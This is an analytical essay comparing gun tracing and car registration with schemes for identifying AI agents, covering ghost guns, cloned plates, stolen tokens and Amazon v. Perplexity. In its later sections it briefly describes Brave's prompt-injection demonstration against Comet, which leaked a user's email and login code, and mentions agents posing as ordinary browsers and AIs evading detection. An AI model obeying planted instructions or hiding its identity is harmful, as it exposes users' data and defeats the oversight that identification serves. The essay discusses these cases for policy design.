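In the Ohio example, the driver says he found the pistol, and the trace leads to a woman in Kentucky who bought it eight months ago. She may say that someone stole it, in which case police can check whether she reported the theft. She may have sold it to a man she met online and still have his number. Or she may have bought it for the driver because he couldn't pass a background check. This is called a straw purchase, and it is a federal crime.

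The time between a gun's sale and its recovery, called time-to-crime, helps police choose between these explanations. ATF treats a gap of less than three years as a possible sign of trafficking. In 2023 the median gap was 2.9 years, and 49% of traced guns had a gap of less than three years. For 2022 and 2023, the median was 2.3 years for pistols but 8.8 years for revolvers.

If a crime gun was stolen, its buyer probably has little to tell police. But ATF concludes that many crime guns reach criminals by other routes, such as straw purchases. It compared the ages of crime guns with the ages of guns in general, reasoning that thieves take whatever they find, so stolen guns should be about as old as the guns people own. Guns sold in 2022 made up 22.0% of the traced guns that police recovered in 2023, but only 6.7% of sales over the previous 20 years.

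This is decent evidence, but part of the excess of newer guns could come from which guns police choose to trace. NSSF's *Firearms Tracing*, a fact sheet from the gun industry's trade association, points out that the data lean towards newer guns because police expect more from tracing them. The fact sheet also quotes ATF's warning that a buyer's name in a trace doesn't suggest the buyer committed a crime.

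Every percentage above depends on which guns police traced. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* includes a disclaimer that traced guns are not a random sample. Police never recover many of the guns that criminals use, they don't trace every gun they recover, and some guns they trace were never used in a crime. ATF thinks the data are representative for places where police trace every crime gun, but not for the country as a whole. In 2021, fewer than half of American law enforcement agencies had signed up to eTrace. The 10% therefore describes only the guns that police traced, and the figure for all crime guns could be higher or lower.

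### How a car leads to a keeper

A vehicle register links a car's VIN and plate number to its keeper, so anyone with access can use either one to look up the keeper's name and address.

The VIN avoids some of the problems with gun serial numbers. Its first three characters identify the maker, the next group describes the type of vehicle, and the last group contains the serial number, so the full VIN is unique across makers. It leaves out the letters I, O and Q because people confuse them with 1 and 0. In North America the ninth character is a check digit. A computer converts the letters to numbers, multiplies each character by a weight that depends on its position, adds up the results and divides by 11. The remainder has to match the ninth character, with X standing for 10. This check catches most typing mistakes before anyone searches for the wrong car.

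A plate can move between cars, for example when a British driver transfers a personalised number to a new vehicle. The register records the move using the VIN. An officer who suspects a plate belongs on another car can compare the VIN on the vehicle with the one on the record.

The keeper's name would soon go out of date if the register recorded only the first sale. Britain keeps the register current with several overlapping methods, most of which give the keeper a reason to cooperate.

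A person who sells a car must tell the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) who the new keeper is, and can be fined up to £1,000 for not doing so. Reporting the sale also benefits the seller, because the agency refunds any full months of remaining vehicle tax, and the buyer's speeding notices go to the seller's house until the agency learns of the sale. California sellers must file a similar notice within five days, which protects them from the buyer's parking tickets.

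Vehicle tax also has to be renewed, and the tax on a British car no longer passes to the buyer, so the new keeper has to deal with DVLA before driving away. Since 2011 DVLA has also compared its register with the insurers' database and written to keepers whose cars appear uninsured, unless they have declared the car off the road. Many American states ask for proof of insurance before they will register a car. These checks don't reach people who ignore the rules altogether, but an ordinary keeper who moves house or sells a car will usually encounter one within a year or two.

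An officer on patrol can type in a plate and see the result in seconds. The record typically gives the car's make, model and colour, the keeper's name and address, and whether anyone has reported the car stolen. British police can also see whether it is insured. If a blue Ford has the plate of a silver Toyota, the officer has a reason to stop it. American officers get similar information from the state's motor vehicle records and can search state and federal databases for stolen cars at the same time.

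A plate look-up doesn't show who is driving. The United States Supreme Court considered this problem in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020). A sheriff's deputy had run the plate of a pickup truck, learned that the owner's licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck without seeing who was at the wheel. The driver turned out to be the owner. The court ruled by eight to one that the deputy could reasonably assume the owner was driving, as long as he had no information to the contrary. If the record had shown an owner in his sixties and the deputy had seen a driver in her twenties, the assumption would not have been reasonable.

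### Keeper liability

When a camera photographs a speeding car from behind, police need more than an assumption about who was driving. Section 172 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 lets British police require the car's keeper to name the driver. The keeper normally has 28 days to reply. Failing to reply carries a fine of up to £1,000 and six penalty points, which is often worse than the penalty for speeding.

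A keeper has a defence if they didn't know who was driving and couldn't have found out with reasonable diligence. A company must also show that it kept no record of its drivers and that keeping none was reasonable, so a firm that wants to avoid trouble keeps a log. If the keeper names someone else, the police write to that person next, and so on until someone admits to driving or a court has to decide.

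In *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against two British motorists who argued that the law forces people to incriminate themselves. The court accepted that the compulsion was direct, but it gave weight to the duties people accept when they keep and drive cars, and to the limits on what information the police could ask for.

Some laws hold a vehicle's owner liable without identifying the driver. New York fines the owner for a red-light camera offence but adds no points to anyone's licence, since the state hasn't shown who was driving. In England, the owner is also liable for council parking penalties, and the law presumes that the registered keeper is the owner. These rules are cheap to run and identify someone who must pay, but they are tolerable mainly because the penalties are small, and few people would accept a prison sentence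 on the same basis.

The duty to name a driver also works only if the keeper tells the truth. Chris Huhne, a former British cabinet minister, went to prison in 2013 because his then wife had falsely accepted his penalty points for a speeding offence ten years earlier.

It is hard to give a figure for plates comparable to the 10% for guns. Police look up enormous numbers of cars whose drivers have done nothing wrong, so there is often no responsible person to find. Another difference is that most keepers either drive the car themselves or know who does, and British law penalises them if they won't say. A gun's first buyer has no such duty under US federal law, and may have legally sold the gun to a stranger and forgotten his name.

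### The two designs side by side

| | Gun trace | Plate look-up |
|---|---|---|
| Where the record is | With makers and dealers, or with ATF if they have closed | In a government register |
| Time to a name | Days, and 16 on average in 2021 | Seconds |
| Age of the binding | It dates from the last known dealer sale, a median of 2.9 years before recovery in 2023 | Usually a year or two at most, because of renewals and sale notices |
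| Person named | The first or last known retail buyer | The current keeper |
| What that person must do | Nothing under federal law, though police can ask questions | In Britain, name the driver |

Plate look-ups are fast because officers can search a single register immediately. A separate duty to report sales and renew registrations keeps the name up to date. If a country scanned every gun dealer's files into one searchable database, police could get the first buyer's name in seconds, but they still wouldn't know who had owned the gun since that sale, which was often years earlier. A slow, scattered system that recorded every resale would give them a more current name. The proposals for AI agents combine these features in different ways, so none exactly matches gun tracing or vehicle registration.

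Signed web requests are closest to gun tracing, but the signing protocol lacks two rules that gun tracing depends on. A gun dealer must answer a trace request within 24 hours and must hand over its records when it closes. Start-ups close at least as readily as gun shops, and without the second rule, a trace will fail if it arrives after the company's servers are gone.

The instance IDs that Chan and colleagues propose are also like gun records, because the deployer keeps the link to the user in its own account files. But the deployer issues a new ID for each chat, so the link is current when the agent acts. The account details can still be out of date if the holder signed up years ago and has since moved or given the password to a colleague. A company that runs agents could face the same rule as a firm with a fleet of vans, and have to show which customer or employee each instance was working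 for.

Hadfield and colleagues' registry is the closest match to car registration, although it would be slower than a police look-up because getting the principal's name may require a legal process. It would stay current only if principals had to renew their entries or report changes, as keepers do. Much like a keeper, the principal is answerable for the agent but did not necessarily give the instruction that caused the harm.

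Drake's hardware-backed registry keeps a central record, as car registration does, but listing a human operator is optional, so a quick search could return no person. Delegated tokens name both the user and the agent, which is more than a plate does, and they can expire within minutes or hours. The company that issued a token keeps its records, as a dealer keeps a gun's. Delegations also expire after a set time in the decentralised ID system of Ramil and colleagues, which keeps the bindings current. But a delegation may lead only to a cryptographic key, and no dealer holds a signed form showing whose key it is.

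## Who stays outside the register?

A dealer's signed form can't help trace a gun that never passed through a dealer. Every register misses some guns, cars or agents, and two rates measure how many. The first is the share of all those in use that lack a valid identifier or a current binding. The second is the same share among those that do harm. A register could cover 98% of all guns and still miss half of those used in murders if murderers sought out unregistered guns.

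### Guns without a serial number

American law treats one part of a gun, the frame or receiver, as the gun itself, and makers must put the serial number there. For years companies sold nearly finished frames, often in a kit with the other parts and the tools. ATF didn't count these as firearms, so the sellers needed no licence and didn't have to mark the frame or run a background check on the buyer. Many kits took less than 30 minutes to assemble, according to The Trace (2024), a news organisation that covers gun violence. A gun made this way is called a privately made firearm, or ghost gun. People also make them with 3D printers.

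ATF asks police to report ghost guns through its tracing system even though it can rarely find a buyer, so a "trace" of one usually just adds to the count of guns recovered. The counts below come from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, and the shares are those counts divided by ATF's totals for all traced crime guns.

| Year | Ghost guns traced | All crime guns traced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 337,903 | 0.5% |
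| 2018 | 2,648 | 354,195 | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 365,937 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 404,518 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 460,024 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 521,559 | 5.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 515,121 | 5.3% |

Part of this rise probably reflects better reporting, because officers have learned to recognise the guns. ATF also thinks police hold many more that they never submitted. However, 11.5% of the items from 2022 and 2023 were machine guns, machine-gun parts or conversion devices. Conversion devices make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically but can't fire anything by themselves. Without all these items, the share for the two years would fall from 5.3% to 4.7%.

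Ghost guns are between two and three times as common among traced crime guns as among all guns. *Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) estimates from a December 2024 national survey that 2.9 million adults own about 10.1 million ghost guns. *NSSF Reports Show Gun Ownership, 2A Exercise Remains Strong* (Workman, 2026) gives the gun industry's estimate of 506.1 million guns in civilian hands. By these estimates, ghost guns are about 2% of all civilian guns.

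That ratio is rough. The survey question covered guns "assembled from a kit, 3-D printed or otherwise put together", so someone who built a rifle around a frame with a serial number might have said yes. The industry's total may also include guns that people have since lost or destroyed. Still, the direction fits the idea that people who can't pass a background check prefer guns that don't require one. The national figure also averages over large local differences. In California, ghost guns rose from under 1% of recovered crime guns in 2016 to more than 18% in 2021, according to The Trace.

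### What happened when the kits needed numbers

A new ATF rule took effect in August 2022. It treats a kit as a firearm if a buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and treats some partly finished frames as frames. Companies that sell either must therefore get a licence, add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. A dealer who takes in an unmarked gun must mark it within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner. People may still build guns at home for their own use, and federal law doesn't require them to add a serial number.

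Makers and gunsmiths sued, arguing that Congress had defined a firearm more narrowly than ATF now did. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) summarizes the reasoning. Justice Gorsuch wrote that "weapon" names a thing by its purpose, so the word can cover an unfinished object whose purpose is obvious. The Gun Control Act also expressly covers starter guns that someone could readily convert to fire bullets, and finishing some kits takes no more work than converting a starter gun. Justice Thomas replied that Congress had included convertible items in its definition of a firearm but had not done so for frames and receivers.

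The majority rejected only the claim that the rule conflicts with the Act in every case, so a company can still argue that its own kit isn't covered. The Court also didn't decide whether the rule is constitutional. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the rule violates the Second Amendment and is too vague. He blocked enforcement only against one maker, Defense Distributed, and against members of a gun-rights group for some of the company's products, so the rule remained in force for other sellers.

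The number of ghost guns that police submitted for tracing rose by 41% in 2022 and by less than 1% in 2023. Several places have since reported declines. Baltimore police recovered more than 500 ghost guns in 2022 and 309 in 2024, according to ABC News. Recoveries in San Diego County fell from 210 in 2023 to 129 in 2024, according to the Times of San Diego (2025).

The decline in ghost guns can't be attributed to the federal rule alone, because California also passed its own restrictions, cities sued kit makers, and gun violence was falling across the country. But California's ghost gun recoveries fell by more than 23% between 2021 and 2023, while The Trace found that recoveries of guns with serial numbers had stayed fairly stable since 2019. A general fall in crime would have reduced both, so the restrictions on kits probably caused much of the decline.

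The lawsuits and the new rule had an unusually easy target, because one company, Polymer80, made more than 88% of the ghost guns from crime scenes between 2017 and 2021 whose maker investigators could identify. By 2024 they had effectively closed it. A rule about sellers does much less to stop a person from making a gun with a 3D printer. In November 2021 investigators searched the basement of a convicted felon in Wisconsin and found several 3D printers, printed frames and a working plastic pistol. An airport-style metal detector didn't react to the pistol.

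### Sales that leave no record

A gun with a valid serial number can still leave the records when its owner sells it privately. The Trace (2017) reported on a national survey that found about 20% of American gun sales took place without a background check, half the share that politicians had cited for years. Sales without a check usually go unrecorded too, because licensed dealers are responsible for both the checks and the records.

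How often people get guns without a background check varies a lot between states. Gun owners in states that require checks on all private sales were much less likely to report getting a gun without one. In *Firearm transactions and background checks in Missouri, USA in 2020*, Weigend Vargas, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 44% of transactions had involved no check. The survey had only 361 respondents, and they reported no check even for 18.5% of their purchases from licensed dealers. Federal law requires dealers to run checks, so some respondents may have misremembered or not noticed.

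Private sales also mattered more to traffickers than ghost guns did, at least until recently. In the trafficking investigations that ATF opened between 2017 and 2021, 40.7% of the cases where agents knew how the traffickers operated involved private individuals dealing guns without a licence, and 3.0% involved people making guns without one.

Sometimes the record exists but nobody asks for it. About 55% of American police agencies used ATF's online tracing system in 2024, according to the Justice Department. The share of recovered guns that were traced may be different, because some agencies are far larger than others and an agency with an account may not trace every gun it recovers. In California alone, police failed to submit more than 90,000 crime guns for tracing over about a decade, The Trace found in 2021. A trafficker who sold one of those guns could not be identified through a trace,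 even if the gun had a serial number.

### Why nearly all cars are on the register

Every two years from 2011 to 2023, the latest year with results, the British government recorded the plates of passing vehicles from the roadside to find out how many were untaxed. In the 2023 survey, which covered 269 sites on weekdays and at weekends, 1.3% of vehicles in traffic were untaxed, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023). The department estimated from this that 498,000 vehicles were untaxed, or 1.2% of all those in active use.

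Even this small figure partly overstates the gap, because an untaxed car normally still has a plate and a keeper on record. But it can also miss cars with copied plates, which can look fully taxed to someone at the roadside.

The rate of untaxed vehicles rose from 0.6% in 2013 to 1.4% in 2015, and the Department for Transport thought changes to vehicle licensing in October 2014 were probably the main reason. The government had abolished the paper disc that drivers displayed on the windscreen to show they had paid, which made evasion harder for passers-by to notice. It had also stopped unused tax from passing to a car's buyer, so buyers could now evade by accident. The survey can't separate the two effects. The rate reached 1.9% in 2021, or 719,000 vehicles, as Autocar's *New UK government figures reveal one in 50 cars untaxed* reported, before falling again.

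Coverage stays high mainly because owners have to take their cars onto public roads, where police and cameras can read the plates. Because vehicle tax has to be renewed every year, the licensing agency can also find untaxed cars without seeing them, by checking which keepers haven't paid. A gun owner who never contacts the authorities again has missed no such payment, so can't be found this way. Most lapses in vehicle tax are also fairly short. Only a quarter of the untaxed vehicles in 2023 had been untaxed for more than six months, according to Honest John's *Half a million untaxed vehicles driving on UK roads* (2024).

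The agency backs this up with penalties. It clamped more than 150,000 untaxed vehicles in 2025, according to DM News' *‘Do it today’ — DVLA alert as around 150,000 cars clamped last year* (2026), and the National Audit Office reports that the agency collected £113 million in fines and penalties in 2025–26. British coverage therefore depends on continuous enforcement, and we shouldn't expect similar results from a register of agents without it.

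A yearly check can miss changes that happen between checks. An American driver can buy car insurance, show proof of it when registering the car and then stop paying. The Insurance Research Council, a research body funded by insurers, estimated that about 15% of American drivers were uninsured in 2023. It compares injury claims that involve uninsured drivers with claims against insured ones, so its figure describes drivers who injure people and may not hold for drivers in general. Most of the uninsured drivers' cars probably had valid plates, so registration still linked the cars to their keepers, but it didn't ensure that the keepers could pay for damage.

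### The Texas paper tags

Texas had a different problem, because fake dealers could get onto its register. A licensed dealer could print a temporary paper tag from the state's online system for a buyer waiting for permanent plates. Fraudsters obtained dealer licences, sometimes for sham businesses, and sold the tags online to people who had not bought a car from them. Federal prosecutors in Houston charged one group with selling more than half a million tags.

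These tags came from the state's own system. A police officer who looked one up could find a record, but no real sale had taken place. A driver could use one to avoid insurance, inspection and tolls, and anyone planning a robbery could buy one for the getaway car.

A 2023 Texas law ended most paper tags from July 2025. Dealers now fit metal plates when they sell a car. The state limits how many plates each dealer holds, based largely on its sales, so a fake dealer can no longer issue tags as fast as it can print them.

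Agent registries could easily repeat the Texan mistake. If many companies can enrol agents, a dishonest company could issue a million valid identifiers in an afternoon. A quota for new registrars would limit the damage, and Drake's hardware requirement would also slow mass registration.

### How many agents show an identifier?

An agent has to visit other people's websites to be useful, much as a car has to use the road. But a website can't reliably detect an agent unless the agent reveals that it is one.

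Most agents have made no special effort to stay outside the register. Staufer and colleagues examined thirty widely used agents for the 2025 AI Agent Index and found that most did not, by default, tell users or third parties that they were AI. Only seven published both a stable program name and the internet addresses they used, which a website needs to check the name. Some agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

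The index counted products, not requests, so one popular agent that signs its requests could account for a lot of traffic. The index is also out of date, because Meta's agent now signs a few of its requests. DataDome's finding about that agent is the closest to a traffic measurement, but it covers only one company.

The overall share of agents without identifiers is hard to measure because nobody knows how many agents there are. A website can count the signed requests it receives, but it can't count the agents that look like people. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, explains that some agents run in a cloud browser and can sign what they send. Others work inside the user's own browser or phone, so the website receives the same cookies and account details that it would get from the person. Software that looks for unusual behaviour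 may catch some of them, but it can't reliably establish who authorised what. British officials could find untaxed cars because even those cars displayed plates, whereas an agent without an identifier may look like another customer.

### Agents that people run themselves

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. Freely available software can turn the model into an agent with no provider to issue an identifier, keep account records or answer police requests. If the person running the agent wants to stay anonymous, no company needs to know the agent exists.

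Like the rule for gun kits, a rule for the big hosted services could raise coverage quickly while most people use a few suppliers. It would leave out people who build their own agents from downloaded models, which are the equivalent of 3D-printed guns. These agents may be harder to contain than printed guns, because printing a gun takes hours and material, while copying a model takes only a download.

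Home-built cars suggest a better approach. A British enthusiast who builds a car in a garage must have it inspected and registered before driving it on the road. The rule works because it applies to everyone who uses the road, whoever built the car. Similarly, someone who runs an open-weight agent could register it, or publish a key and sign its requests, before it opened a bank account or placed large orders. Because the weights are open, the pressure to register has to come from the people and businesses the agent deals with.

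Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility of AIs that have no human principal and run on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection. Such an agent might have good reason to avoid a registry, and there would be no person to penalize for its failure to register.

### Will only the honest register?

Identification schemes also cover people who break the law, though critics often say that only honest people will comply. That claim is wrong about cars, since thieves and reckless drivers own taxed cars registered in their own names. Ghost guns are overrepresented in crime, so the critics are partly right about guns, but about 95% of traced crime guns aren't ghost guns. Many criminals use whatever guns they can get, and most of those left the factory with a serial number.

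Counterparties can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, as is usually suggested, but whether this is practical depends on how many honest agents have registered. Suppose that 10,000 of a million agents are fraudulent, and that 2,000 of those register to look respectable.

| | If 10% of honest agents register | If 95% of honest agents register |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent share of registered agents | 2.0% | 0.2% |
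| Fraudulent share of unregistered agents | 0.9% | 13.9% |
| Honest agents that a shop turns away if it requires registration | 891,000 | 49,500 |

When only 10% of honest agents are registered, registration is a bad sign, as the TRUSTe certificate was for websites. A shop that insisted on it would lose nine in ten of its honest agent customers to competitors, so few shops would go first. At 95%, a missing identifier is a good reason to refuse an agent, and refusing turns away few honest customers. A voluntary scheme could get stuck at a low level of registration, whereas a law that required all shops to check at once would remove the advantage of not checking. The American survey of gun owners offers some support for such a law, since sales without checks were much rarer in states that require checks on private sales. Those states differ in other ways too, so the law may not explain the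 whole difference.

Refusing unregistered agents also gives them a reason to pose as people. Loosemore recommends a rule of "No signature, no entry" for agents that openly identify themselves as agents, and a second set of protections for everyone else. A service could cap spending, ask the account holder to confirm an unusual payment, send a receipt and allow the transaction to be undone. These measures work whether the customer is a person, a registered agent or an agent posing as a person.

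None of this would stop an agent that breaks into a computer, because it doesn't need the victim to agree to deal with it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had no reason to identify themselves. But such agents still need computers to run on, and Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents could have to show more than an ID before they rent AI chips. That check would still miss attackers who run agents on their own computers.

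## What happens when identifiers are removed, forged or borrowed?

Even when a maker or registry issues identifiers properly, people can try to escape a trace. They can remove or hide a mark, copy someone else's, or do harm with a gun, car or agent correctly registered to another person.

### Removed serial numbers

Few traced crime guns have an obliterated serial number, one removed or damaged so that it can't be read. According to ATF, the tracing centre received 9,362 requests for such guns in 2021, or 1.7% of the total. The share was 4.1% in 2004, and it fell mainly because police began tracing many more guns of every kind. The number of such requests fell much less, from 10,870 in 2004.

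ATF's *General Findings*, a chapter of its report on crime guns from 1999, gives much higher rates of obliterated serial numbers, at 9% for semi-automatic pistols and nearly 5% for revolvers. These rates cover only eleven cities, which ATF picked because each had submitted at least 85 guns with obliterated numbers, so cities with few such guns were left out. The national figure may be too low. ATF noted in the same report that police didn't consistently trace these guns, and some may see little point in sending a gun without a number to a tracing centre.

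A missing serial number can itself be a lead, because whoever removed it probably expected police to find the gun. Of the handguns both sold and traced in 1999, 22% came from the multiple sales that dealers have to report, compared with 51% of those with obliterated numbers. The second figure is based on only 35 guns, but it fits the behaviour of a trafficker who buys in bulk and doesn't want the guns traced to the shop.

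Laboratories can sometimes recover a serial number that has been ground off, because stamping it into the gun compresses the metal underneath and some of that damage remains. Examiners usually bring the number out with chemicals or magnetic particles. *Validation and Evaluation of Magneto-Optical Imaging Technology for Recovering Obliterated Serial Numbers* assessed a sensor that shows the number in real time without damaging the gun, although it works only on some metals.

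ATF's figures show how often it traced obliterated guns, not how often laboratories restored the numbers. It traced 27.7% of them between 2000 and 2021, and 23.1% in 2021 alone. For crime guns in general, the centre found a purchaser about 79.5% of the time in 2021. If a restored number leads to a buyer as often as an intact one, police had a usable number for roughly this share of obliterated guns:

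0.231 / 0.795 ≈ 0.29

This estimate is rough because ATF may define a successful trace differently in the two sets of figures. It also includes guns that no laboratory examined, so the success rate for the guns that were examined is probably higher.

Removing a serial number therefore often prevents a trace, but knowingly possessing a gun with an obliterated number is a federal felony punishable by up to five years in prison, whoever removed the number. A federal judge in West Virginia held in 2022 that this law violated the Second Amendment, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2024. Prosecutors don't need a trace to bring the charge, since the damaged gun is the evidence. No such rule applies to an agent that leaves out its identifier, and most websites still accept requests without one.

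### Unreadable plates

A driver who wants to avoid tolls or speeding fines only has to fool a camera, and some plates that look normal to a police officer are hard for a camera to read. In 2025 the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety reported that as many as one in 15 British vehicles might have plates altered to avoid cameras. Such vehicles would be about five times as common as untaxed vehicles were in the 2023 roadside survey. However, the one-in-15 figure is an upper estimate from an informal group of MPs and peers who want tighter rules, while the figure for untaxed vehicles comes from a government survey.

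A panel appointed by New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority estimated that toll evasion cost the authority $46 million in 2022. The authority had an interest in showing the problem was serious, but it also had the best records. Toll evasion includes ignoring a bill as well as hiding a plate, so unreadable plates explain only part of the loss.

### Agents that look like browsers

An agent's operator can hide the agent without damaging anything, by making its requests look like those of an ordinary browser. The best-known dispute about this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

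Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example with a user-agent string. This is the line in a web request that identifies the program sending it. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon says Perplexity disguised the assistant as a normal Chrome browser.

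Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

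The court didn't establish a general right for agents to hide. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that Amazon can still bring other claims, such as breach of its terms of service. The result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Comet can therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the case continues in the lower court.

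Even without a user-agent string, Amazon knew which customer's account was placing each order, so it could find a person if something went wrong. But it couldn't tell whether that person or the assistant had chosen the product, which would matter if the customer later denied wanting it. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that supported Amazon, argued that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what it does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, replies that users operate the tool. On that view, the user would be the natural one to blame for a bad order, even if Perplexity's software was at fault.

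The case also shows why an honest company may leave out an identifier. A driver who displays a plate is allowed on the road, but Amazon wanted the identifier so it could keep the assistant out of its store. Websites that want agents to identify themselves will have to let at least some of them in.

### Copied plates and VINs

A copied plate can do more harm than a missing one, because a look-up returns a plausible but wrong name. A driver copies the plate of a car of the same make and colour, and that car's keeper gets the fines. Transport for London cancelled nearly 37,000 penalty charges in 2023 because of cloned plates, up from about 22,000 in 2021. These figures leave out wrong fines that keepers paid or contested without success.

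VIN cloning makes a stolen car easier to sell. Thieves give the stolen car the number of a similar, legally registered car, often from another state, so the buyer's check finds a clean history. The check digit doesn't reveal the fraud, because the copied number is real. In 2009 the FBI described a Florida-based ring that had cloned more than 1,000 stolen cars and sold them to buyers in 20 states.

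Registries can catch some copied identifiers by looking for contradictions. No car can pass cameras in Glasgow and Dover ten minutes apart, and no VIN should belong to one car in Ohio and another in Florida. This method is much less useful for agents. Two requests with the same identifier, sent from different continents in the same second, may come from two copies of an agent that one company is legitimately running.

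Cryptographic signatures make an AI agent much harder to clone than a car. Anyone who sees a number plate can copy it, but signing a new request requires the company's private key, no matter how many signed requests someone has seen. A website that checks signatures can therefore reject an agent that falsely uses another company's name.

### Genuine identifiers in the wrong hands

A signature can't show whether the right person is using the key. Similarly, a successful gun trace can't show whether the right person is using the gun, even when the serial number is intact and the dealer's records are accurate.

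ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* covers cases opened between 2017 and 2021. Where agents knew how the traffickers operated, 39.5% of cases involved straw purchasers, 17.3% involved guns stolen from licensed dealers, and 7.9% involved guns stolen from private owners. The last figure probably understates private theft, because ATF generally doesn't investigate it. *BATF Gun Trace Data and the Role of Organized Gun Trafficking* (1999) objects more broadly that the argument that trafficking is a major source of criminals' guns relies heavily on traces police chose to request and on traffickers who were caught.

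A straw purchaser's name misleads investigators only at first, because the purchaser usually knows who received the gun, whereas a theft victim may not know who took it.

It is hard to tell a straw purchaser from an owner whose gun was stolen. Dealers must report a theft or loss within 48 hours of discovering it, and they reported 472,820 missing guns between 2000 and 2021. But federal law doesn't require private owners to report a theft, so a straw purchaser can tell police that the gun was stolen last year, and the lack of a theft report doesn't prove that they are lying. Some states do require owners to report thefts, which makes this lie riskier and helps honest owners show that they reported the theft before the gun was used in a crime.

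AI services have already had the equivalent of stolen license plates. Software that uses a hosted model usually sends an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer to charge. Microsoft sued a group that it said had used customers' stolen credentials to produce harmful images with its AI service. The service's records would at first have led to those customers.

In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer databases. The databases accepted the attackers' requests because the tokens were genuine. Google warned that the attackers might have used the tokens to reach data at more than 700 organisations.

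Companies can limit this kind of damage. A token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to a thief. A key locked inside a security chip is hard to copy, although an attacker who controls the computer may still be able to use it. Reporting a theft quickly also helps, but websites may still accept a stolen signing key for a while.

An agent can also do harm while its key is safe and its operator is honest. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them may mistake them for its user's wishes. In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated this on Comet by hiding instructions in a web forum comment and asking Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions, found the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted them publicly.

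An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in text it reads, and guns and cars have no close equivalent to this. If a hijacked agent signed its requests, every signature would be valid and would point to the company or user the attacker had exploited. To clear themselves, that company or user would need a record of what the agent had read just before it misbehaved. A register of agents wouldn't contain that record, so operators would have to keep it.

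| What happened | Gun or car | Agent | Does a signature help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removed or hid the mark | A filed serial number or an unreadable plate | An agent that looks like an ordinary browser | No | A reason to show the mark, such as access to the shop |
| Someone copied the mark | A cloned plate or VIN | An agent that uses another company's name | Yes, if the website checks it | Looking for contradictions in the records |
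| Someone stole the genuine thing | A stolen gun or plate | A stolen key or token | No, until websites stop accepting the key | Fast reporting and tokens that expire quickly |
| Someone obtained it for another person | A straw purchase | An account opened for a fraudster | No | Questioning the account holder, who may know the fraudster |
| An outsider changed its behaviour | No close equivalent | An agent that follows planted instructions | No | Spending limits and records of what the agent read |

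### Ballistic databases and microstamping

Since people can remove serial numbers, several American states looked for marks that would be harder to avoid. A gun leaves small scratches and dents on every cartridge case it fires. Around 2000, Maryland and New York passed laws to use these marks as a kind of second serial number. Makers had to supply a fired case with each new handgun, and the state stored an image of it that police could connect to the sale. If police later found a case at a crime scene, they could search the images for the gun that fired it, even if they hadn't recovered the gun.

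Neither state got much from its database. Maryland had collected more than 300,000 cartridge cases, at a cost of about $5 million, when it abandoned the programme in 2015. The Baltimore Sun reported that police had never solved a crime with the database, although prosecutors did use one match in a 2005 murder trial. New York had also found very few matches by the time it stopped in 2012.

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, recommended against building a national database of images of the marks new guns leave on ammunition, largely because of its scale. The computer only ranks the stored images by similarity, and an examiner then compares the best candidates. Guns of the same model can leave similar marks, and one gun can leave different marks on different brands of ammunition.

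Suppose that for one in 10,000 unrelated guns, the cartridge case on file resembles the crime-scene case at least as closely as the right gun's does. In Maryland's database of about 300,000 guns, about 30 wrong guns would then tie with the right one or rank above it, and a patient examiner might manage to check them all. But ATF estimates that licensed dealers sold an average of at least 11.75 million guns a year from 2003 to 2022. At that rate, a national database covering ten years of sales would produce about 11,750 wrong guns for every search. Even the right match would lead only to the gun's first buyer.

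Microstamping avoids the problem of similar marks. The maker engraves a tiny code inside the gun, usually on the firing pin, and the gun stamps it on each cartridge case as it fires. Police could read the code as they would a serial number. But in tests the code has not always been legible, and owners can damage or replace the engraved part.

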